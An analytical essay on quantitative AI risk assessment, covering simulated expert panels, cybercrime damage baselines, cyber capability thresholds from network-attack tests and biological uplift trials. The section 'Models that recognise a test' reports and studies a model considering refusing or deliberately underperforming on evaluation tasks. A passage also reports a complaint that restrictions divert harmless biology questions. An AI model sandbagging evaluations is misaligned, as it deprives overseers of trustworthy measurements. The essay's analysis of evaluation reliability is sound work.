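SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimates that using human experts for one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. The team therefore also used five simulated experts for all nine scenarios, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying two factors that are each 70% lower makes the total about 11 times lower, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

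Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with a full Delphi procedure, using two other language models. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows the panels' final medians for the most capable AI. The last two columns are products of those medians.

| Panel | Gangs | Attempts per gang a year | Attacks a year | Multiple of baseline |
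|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | 4.2 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | 79 |

If a regulator wanted to act when AI tripled the number of attacks, all three panels' estimates would support a warning at this level of AI, but only the Opus panel's would if the threshold were a tenfold increase. Analysts cannot correct simulated experts with a single adjustment, because Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than people did and Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

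The written reasons did not explain the gap, since both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and the limited capacity of ransomware services, but gave very different estimates. Changing the language model also affected the estimates more than changing the profile. In the first round, different profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the panel's answers, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five profiles on one language model therefore provide much less variety than five people.

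To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels did much worse when the names of the systems and benchmarks were hidden. The models were not relying only on memorised scores, since their errors on Cybench were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the scores without other information.

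These results show skill at judging a new system from similar ones. They give less reason to trust estimates of how many gangs much better AI would create, because there are no similar cases to compare. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system had outperformed all the others, which is the situation that matters most for a warning. The ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals.

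A model's agreement with people is weaker evidence of accuracy. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals with AI were to succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other. Language models are also trained on the same kinds of reports that experts read, so their estimates could share mistakes.

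One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from unclear wording. The experts' worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay and a 30% payment rate. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, less than a third as much. This was a reasonable reading, since the question asked for the average over all successful attacks. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

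Discussion made this problem worse. The only Opus expert that had started from the higher figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others' estimates were much lower. People also feel pressure to conform, and the human experts' estimates moved closer together in the second round too. A narrower range after discussion may therefore mean that the experts learned something, or only that they deferred to the majority.

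### Asking about the total instead

One reader of SaferAI's summary argued that specialists would give better answers if SaferAI described an AI model to them in detail and asked directly how much damage it would cause in a year. Specialists can then allow for effects the formula leaves out, since more criminals may join in when attacks become profitable and defenders may spend more when losses rise. The formula holds defences fixed and treats its factors as independent. If the number of attackers rose in proportion to their success rate, doubling the success rate would quadruple the harm, but the formula would only double it. Better defences would instead tend to make the formula overestimate the harm.

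SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question leads people to imagine different scenarios. A total alone also does not show where the risk comes from. The reader answered that if experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and using the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The reader seems right, although SaferAI's approach at least lets critics see the formula and change it.

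*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small expert survey, asked about the total damage from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI able to support worm attacks was widely available, their median estimate of expected damage in 2026 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The estimated chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more that year roughly tripled. SaferAI's model handles such rare disasters poorly. Murray and colleagues ask about uncertainty in average harm, which may give rare disasters too little weight, and they recommend modelling them separately.

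SaferAI compares its work to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first to estimate accident risks systematically. The regulator partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such failures. This precedent is a reason to build the model even if its first numbers are wrong, but it is a weaker reason to trust those numbers.

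SaferAI is extending the method to biological and other weapons, and plans to add evidence from incidents and more realistic hacking tests. It also hopes to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the total, and to use the total to correct the parts. When it published the summary, it had not yet compared its models with real incidents. Murray and colleagues suggest one way to do this: if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that never appears in the yearly figures, that would count against the model. Passing this test would be harder to interpret, because an estimate with ten times too many gangs and a success rate ten times too low would still give the right total.

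## A cyber threshold built on uncertain damage figures and few test runs

A risk limit set in dollars depends on estimates of how much cybercrime costs today, while a limit set as a multiple of today's cybercrime does not. Anterola and colleagues used a dollar limit when they adapted SaferAI's method to assess whether a company can safely give the public an AI model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They set the limit at $1 billion in added damage a year, a figure they took from California's SB-53. Their conclusion that unrestricted public access exceeds this limit holds across the whole range of damage estimates, but their figure for how strong a company's safeguards must be varies tenfold over that range.

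### What cybercrime costs today

Published estimates of global cybercrime damage range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 of them and produces its own, which counts stolen money, cleanup costs and spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

| Part | Evidence | Main judgement | Estimate per year |
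|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies | UK survey of 2,180 businesses | All incidents together cost three times as much as the worst one | $200 billion |
| Individuals | US survey of about 10,000 adults in 2020 | The six crimes in the survey make up 30% of the total | $200 billion |
| Defence | Three market estimates, from $155 billion to $244 billion | Half of the spending is clean-up, already counted above | $100 billion |

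In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money. The worst incident cost this smaller group £8,260 on average, or about $730 per business when spread across all UK businesses. The survey did not measure the combined cost of all incidents. The worldwide total for businesses and public bodies would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident mattered, and about $1.2 trillion if each of the roughly 20 attacks a year were as bad. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the cost of the worst incident by three because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage. They then used the size of the world economy to scale the result up to a global figure.

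The figure for individuals is similarly sensitive. The six crimes in the US survey made up about 30% of cybercrime complaints in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. The paper lists the 14% among its inputs, but its formula uses 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimated losses for individuals to about $440 billion a year and the overall total to about $740 billion, instead of $500 billion.

The authors' 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose this range by judgement rather than calculation, but a rough check supports it. In 2024 the FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from complaints filed mostly by Americans. Assuming losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report one crime in ten, and about $70 billion if they report nine in ten.

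### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure. For each kind, they apply the expected-harm formula to the extra attempts AI causes. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year and a loss of $10,000 per success. AI increases attempts by 20%, or 16 million, and 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in losses. For ransomware against large companies, AI adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of them succeed, and each success costs $4 million, which adds $12 billion. Added losses across all ten kinds total $67.9 billion, about 13.6% of the baseline.

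Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that almost everything in this calculation except the $500 billion is a guess. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would match the baseline. They also guessed how many attempts AI adds and, for most kinds of attack, how often those attempts succeed. No expert panel estimated these values, whereas SaferAI used one for its ransomware study.

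The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten runs. But the simulation starts with the attacker already inside an undefended network. Anterola and colleagues separately break the same kind of attack into stages, multiply the chances of success at each stage, and get 8.4%. They treat this sevenfold gap as an open question.

The calculation also counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out the harm existing criminals could add by using AI. The paper assumes that AI raises success rates in six kinds of attack. If existing criminals reached those same rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

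### A conclusion that survives the range

The table shows how the results change with the baseline. "Vetted users" means the company checks who its customers are and monitors what they do.

| Baseline | Added harm, public access | Public access with safety filters | Vetted users only | Largest share of public exposure that keeps harm under $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $0.06 billion | 7.4% |
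| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $0.32 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $78.7 billion | $0.63 billion | 0.74% |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in every row. It would fall below the limit only if the baseline were under $7.4 billion, which is less than half of what victims reported to the FBI alone. The guesses about AI could also be much too high without changing the result. Even with the lowest baseline, AI would have to add less than 1% to cybercrime, instead of 13.6%, for the harm to stay under the limit.

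Anterola and colleagues did not run the Monte Carlo simulation that SaferAI's method calls for, so the table varies only the baseline. A rough calculation suggests that a simulation would not change the conclusion about public access. It assumes that the baseline follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the published 90% range, that AI's percentage effect has a 90% range from a tenth of the paper's value to ten times that value, and that the two are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the added harm is below $1 billion is about 1%.

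The calculation's weakest assumption is that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues test this by assuming that better defences prevent some of the added harm from the four low-skill kinds of attack, which account for $49.65 billion of the total. The total falls to $43.1 billion if defences prevent half of that harm, and to $18.25 billion if they prevent all of it, or about $3.7 billion with the lowest baseline. The conclusion still holds in each case.

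However, this test only counts defenders' effect on the crimes that AI adds. AI could also help them stop crimes that would have happened anyway, and a 14% fall in existing cybercrime would offset the increase. The $67.9 billion therefore measures the harm criminals do with AI, not the change in total damage. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect could be beneficial, but that would not necessarily justify public access, because a company can give a model to defenders without giving it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

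The comparison with SB-53 is also loose. The law's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the figure only as a reference point and do not suggest that any single attack would reach the legal threshold.

Yearly crime statistics could not confirm the estimate either. A rise from $500 billion to $568 billion is far smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline, and an increase of $1 billion would add only 0.2%. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that AI's effect is too small to detect in the totals. They recommend watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom fraud gangs recruit.

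### A conclusion that depends on the baseline

A company that decides against unrestricted access needs to know how much exposure its safeguards may leave. The maximum share is $1 billion divided by the harm under public access, which runs from 7.4% with the lowest baseline to 0.74% with the highest. A company whose safeguards leave 2% of the exposure would add about $0.3 billion of harm if the baseline is $100 billion, $1.4 billion if it is $500 billion and $2.7 billion if it is $1 trillion. Only the first figure is within the $1 billion limit, so nobody could tell whether the company had met the limit without knowing the baseline.

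Better data on cybercrime would help only companies in that middle zone. If the other inputs are right, safeguards that leave 20% of the exposure fail and those that leave 0.5% pass, whatever the baseline. But with the tenfold uncertainty about AI's effect in the earlier illustration, the permissible share has a 90% range of about 0.2% to 31%.

All three figures for vetted users in the table are below the $1 billion limit, but they depend on guesses about how well vetting works. Anterola and colleagues assume that after vetting, 0.1% of the exposure to the least skilled criminals remains, as does 9% of the exposure to state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. If the true shares were twice as high, vetted access would exceed the limit with the highest baseline, and if they were four times as high, it would exceed the limit with the central one. With the same tenfold uncertainty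 in each direction applied to the overall share, the chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 22%.

Anterola and colleagues reach much the same view. They make a strong claim only about public access and describe the percentages as targets for auditors. Auditors would have to measure how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself.

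### The proposed trigger

Another reason the dollar estimate makes a poor trigger is that it barely depends on the capability being tested. Even for an AI model that never completes the simulated network attack, the calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm, because the estimates for phishing and other simple crimes stay the same. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their minimum threshold directly on the test. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

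The test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The AI has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. No model from before 2026 had completed the test. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact method that Anterola and colleagues specify.

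| Model | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The method, Clopper–Pearson, excludes any true rate that would make the observed result, or a more extreme one, less than 2.5% likely. A model that succeeds 31% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.69^10), so ten failures exclude only rates above about 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the rate for Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten runs are too few to establish that. The interval's upper limit would fall below 5% only after 72 straight failures.

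The intervals also leave the order of the leading models uncertain. Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least as large as six completions to two would appear by chance about one time in six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 three completions, and a gap at least as large as six to three would appear by chance more than one time in three.

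### Why the confidence interval adds no protection

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the interval to be above zero, so that a single noisy result cannot decide the matter. But one success satisfies this rule however many runs there are, because a model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed. With one success in ten runs, for example, the interval starts at 0.25%. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one success.

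A model with a true rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs (1 − 0.95^10). If two companies each have such a model, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them will have to strengthen its safeguards. The chance of triggering the rule rises to 92% in 50 runs, so a company that tests thoroughly is more likely to face restrictions. Anterola and colleagues would prevent companies from exploiting this by fixing the number of runs in advance.

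A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate is 5%, a model needs three successes in ten runs or seven in 50.

| True success rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 7 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 90% |

With ten runs, the stricter rule prevents nearly all triggers caused by luck, but it misses two thirds of models that succeed 20% of the time. It would also classify GPT-5.5 differently based on OpenAI's two successes than on AISI's three. Fifty runs solve most of this problem because they distinguish fairly well between models that succeed 5% of the time and models that succeed 20% of the time.

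One argument for the simpler rule, made by Anterola and colleagues, is that people can dispute any particular cut-off, whereas moving from no completions to some is a clear change. A lucky success is also evidence of ability, and criminals can try again. Someone who attacks 100 networks with a 5% success rate gets into about five. If even a low success rate is dangerous, missed alarms matter more than alarms set off by luck, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of completing none of ten runs. Either way, the remedy is more runs.

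### The computing budget

A success rate also depends on how long the AI is allowed to work. Developers measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, especially for recent models.

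Suppose a model completes the attack 2% of the time with 10 million tokens and 10% of the time with 100 million. In ten runs, it has an 18% chance of triggering the rule with the smaller budget and a 65% chance with the larger one. A company free to choose the budget could avoid the threshold without making its model safer. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens, and also fix the software that lets the model use hacking tools.

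A fixed budget makes results comparable, but criminals can exceed it. Ten failures at 100 million tokens are weak evidence that an attacker who can afford a billion would also fail, and more people will be able to afford a billion as computing gets cheaper. Testing each model at several budgets would show how quickly its success rate rises with the budget.

### Later models in 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 met the trigger three months before Anterola and colleagues published it in July, so it gives no advance warning, though it can still serve as a common minimum. They propose further thresholds for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help. They think AI has passed the first for open-source software, where one system of AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

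By then, the usual tests were becoming too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that companies were already redesigning how they measure these abilities. AISI built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth.

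Small samples hardly matter for results this extreme. The 95% interval is 74% to 100% for 12 out of 12 and 72% to 100% for 11 out of 11, so either model would trigger any of the rules in the earlier table. More runs would also be affordable, at least in computing costs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at about $50.

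The choice of test now matters more than the number of runs. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of network attack simulations and GPT-6 Astra in 100%. The two models look almost equal in those simulations, whereas Zero Energy separates them completely. GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection (52% against 51%), and it did not break into any fully hardened target.

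The success rates are much more certain than how well they carry over to real networks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had said in May that it was developing tests with active defences, which Zero Energy lacks.

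## Biological uplift trials and estimates that cannot be checked

AISI can measure how often an AI model succeeds in attacking a simulated network. Nobody can run a comparable test of a biological attack, and there are almost no past cases to count. When Anterola and colleagues applied their expected-harm formula to biological weapons, they could not base any of its three factors on observation. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, no one has seen an attacker complete every stage, and the harm per success is a hypothetical number of casualties. Unlike errors in ransomware estimates, which breach reports can eventually reveal, errors in these estimates may never be discovered.

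AI may also help much more with planning, which depends mainly on information, than with later stages, which depend on materials and practical skill. If AI raised the chance of completing a planning stage from 60% to 90% and changed nothing else, overall success would become 1.5 times as likely. Even perfect planning could then raise the overall chance by only another 11% in relative terms. Anterola and colleagues warn that the later stages may not keep limiting AI's effect in this way, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools are already weakening the practical barriers.

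### How an uplift trial works

Companies measure how much an AI model helps people with a related task. In an uplift trial, one group works with an AI model and the internet, while a control group has only the internet. Graders mark everyone's work against the same list of requirements, and

uplift ratio = average score with AI / average score without AI

Biological uplift trials compare scores, whereas researcher uplift concerns the amount of research people produce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

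In a trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The control group scored 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53. In its threat analysis, the company treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk.

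Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger, which was reasonable for such a small trial. If ±13 is a 95% range for each group's average, the ratio could be from about 1.6 to 5.4, which includes both levels. If ±13 is instead the standard deviation among nine participants, the range is still about 1.8 to 4.

The upper level, a ratio of 5, was also impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had set an alternative level of 0.8 on the raw scale, but this shows that a ratio can depend on the marking scheme as much as on the AI.

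### The ratios of 1.82 and 1.97

In a more demanding trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a complete virology laboratory protocol. The marking scheme has 96 points and 18 critical requirements, and failing any one of these requirements would ruin the procedure. Anthropic decided in advance that either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing capability.

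| Model | Average score | Uplift ratio | Critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Opus 4.5, as first reported | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5, as later reported | 0.61 | Not given | 5.6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | Not given | 6.6 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | Not given | Not given | 4.3 | 3 |

The ratio of 1.97 compares ten people who had Opus 4.5 with eleven who did not, according to a later Anthropic system card. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these ratios without confidence intervals, so both the approach to 2 and the later fall may be indistinguishable from noise.

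A rough calculation shows how uncertain the measured uplift ratios are. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the 95% range for the Opus 4.5 ratio is about 1.5 to 2.7. For Opus 4, assuming ten people in each group, it is about 1.3 to 2.7. A repeat of the Opus 4.5 trial could easily have given a ratio above 2 with the same model. Showing that a measured ratio of 1.97 was really below 2 would take about 3,000 people in each group.

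The different time limits also make the two trials harder to compare. The published figures imply that the control group scored about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial, which allowed twice as much time. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control score would give a ratio of 2.4. Anthropic rightly compared each group with the control group from the same trial, but extra time may help people with AI more or less than it helps people without it, so the longer limit could explain part of the rise from 1.82 to 1.97.

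In February 2026, Anthropic lowered the score for Opus 4.5 from 0.668 to 0.61. If the control score did not change, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.8. That drop is larger than the gap between 1.97 and the signal level.

Opus 4.6 then scored 0.52, with one more critical failure on average than Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group and the same assumed spread, two equally helpful models would produce a gap of at least 0.09 about one time in seven. The Opus 4.6 group also had one day less, so the trial is weak evidence of a decline, though the decline may be real.

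### Where the danger level came from

Anthropic published no calculation connecting a ratio of 2 to a level of harm. The company said it might revise its signals, which it called "highly conservative" because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. A doubled score could therefore mean that nobody's chance of success had changed, or that many people had gone from certain failure to a fair chance.

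The count of critical failures is easier to interpret. Suppose the 18 requirements are equally difficult and independent. With an average of 4.5 failures, a protocol has a 75% chance of meeting each requirement and a 0.6% chance of meeting all 18 (0.75^18). With an average of 1.8 failures, the chance of meeting all 18 is 15%. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a skilled person gets many steps right, so a few participants could do much better than this suggests.

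In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the signal level from 4.5 failures to 1.8, arguing that this better represented the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. The arithmetic supports that argument if the aim is to detect protocols that might work, but the old level would be reached sooner, which is an advantage in an early warning.

Two months after the change, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old signal but was far from meeting the new one. None of the twelve participants produced a complete protocol, and the best made two critical errors. No successes among twelve people is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

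Anthropic also ran the model by itself five times, and these attempts averaged 4.0 failures. The company placed them between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human participants' results. If the model alone does about as well as biologists using it, the trial may mostly measure the quality of the model's own answer, and a less qualified person might get much of the same benefit.

A ratio of 2 is hard to interpret without its context. In a separate trial of Opus 4.6, twenty biologists designed new biological workflows, and those with AI scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would also need to see some participants fully succeed before it was concerned, and no plan convinced the graders. It therefore treated a ratio of about 2 as tolerable in this trial, although a ratio above 2 would have been an important signal in the other trial.

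### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that people are testing it. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could explain the weaker result for Opus 4.6. Suppose a control group scores 0.34 and full help from a model would raise scores to 0.70, a ratio of 2.06. If the model gives no useful help to one participant in five, the average falls to 0.63 and the ratio to 1.85. The model would appear to fall below the signal level, even though the participants it fully helped would still average 0.70.

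In June 2026, Anthropic reported some direct evidence of underperformance. The version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or doing worse on a small fraction of harmful or potentially harmful biology tasks. The company thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions. It may be right, but a small effect can matter when a result is within a few hundredths of the level. Adding participants would not remove the effect, because they would all be using the same model.

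### From written plans to laboratory work

In an earlier controlled study, published in 2024, RAND had teams plan attacks with or without the AI models of the time. Anterola and colleagues report that the study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This was useful evidence about those models, but a small study can miss a real effect, and today's models are far more capable. Like Anthropic's trials, the study also tested what people could write rather than what they could do in a laboratory.

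*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of practical tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it does not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate.

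More people succeeded at individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In cell culture, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without, a ratio of 1.25 (range roughly 0.97 to 1.6). People with AI also needed less time and fewer attempts. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe. Novices may also not notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. These are good reasons not to treat a high score on a written test as a measure of danger. They may weaken as models improve, and they apply less to trained scientists.

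### Estimating a yearly risk

Trials measure how much AI helps people with a task, so someone must still estimate how much that help raises the chance of a catastrophe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate this. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. When they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test, the median rose to 1.5%.

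Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it in the spring of 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who fully accepted the conditional estimate should therefore have raised their estimate of the present risk to 1.5% about five years earlier than expected. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI's progress on tests.

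Unlike the timing forecast, which had a clear answer, the risk forecast may not be resolved for centuries. Someone who thinks yearly chances of 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 47% after ten years without such an epidemic. Lowering it to 5% would take about 240 years without one.

Still, a large error in such an estimate may not change the decision. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, or at least 120 if the experts' estimate of the increase is ten times too high. But their estimate could also be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and nothing in the historical record would show it.

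The experts thought precautions could remove most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The proportional reduction may be more useful than the absolute figures, because an expert who exaggerates every risk by the same factor still gets the proportion right, but it is no easier to check against actual epidemics.

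### Safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help for people with basic scientific training. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule the danger out. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as though it met the company's threshold, despite lacking definitive evidence that it did.

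The choice of default matters because small trials often cannot show whether a model is above or below the danger threshold. Suppose that danger begins at a ratio of 2, each group has ten people, and scores vary as in the earlier illustration. A company that acts only when the whole 95% range is above 2 would fail to act more than half the time on a model with a true ratio of 2.5. A company that acts unless the whole range is below 2 would restrict a model with a true ratio of 1.5 more than half the time. With 40 people in each group, each kind of mistake would happen about one time in twenty.

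The argument for restricting first is that failing to restrict a dangerous model does more harm than restricting a safe one. If restrictions cost society $100 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. Unlike an epidemic, a restriction is also reversible. Restricting first gives companies a reason to run larger trials, because they can avoid the restrictions only with better evidence. If they had to act only on proof of danger, they could avoid restrictions by running a small, inconclusive trial.

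The objection is that such a rule may eventually apply to every new model, and the threshold would then give no information about which models are more dangerous. In 2025, models already scored well above the experts' average of 22% on a virology test, so the test could no longer rule anything out. In September 2026, Anthropic still said its models were "conservatively treated" as having passed the lower threshold.

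Restrictions also affect people with harmless questions. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passes users to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. One company's restrictions have limited value if an attacker can get similar help elsewhere or steal the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities.

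The rule seems right for the first serious doubt about a model, provided that companies keep trying to resolve it. But the rule needs a stated probability. In its February risk report, Anthropic described the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new kinds as "low", with substantial uncertainty. One reader could take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another could take it to mean one in ten thousand, and they would then disagree about which precautions were worthwhile.

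Anthropic has not applied the rule consistently to its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear" than before and restricted advanced biology anyway. Adding safeguards without declaring a crossing was sensible, but it makes the verdict less important, since outsiders cannot tell what further safeguards a declared crossing would have brought.

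The strongest evidence about that threshold came from an exercise in which pairs of people used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would occur one time in five, and it would not be very surprising even if the specialists had a small advantage. Every team used AI, so the exercise could not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

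When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, and graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Five teams are too few to show that a gap has closed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision about Mythos 5.1, highlights Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that require so much human work.

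### What researchers can still validate

Researchers can test some of the links between a score and a catastrophe without waiting for the catastrophe. For example, they could ask people to write protocols for harmless procedures, have others carry them out, and see how well the protocols' scores predict success in the laboratory. If doubling a score raised laboratory success by only a quarter, companies would have a reason to choose a different signal level.

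Experts can also forecast the results of uplift trials before the trials begin. Analysts could then score these forecasts the same way they score answers to calibration questions, and the forecasts would concern a subject much closer to the risk.

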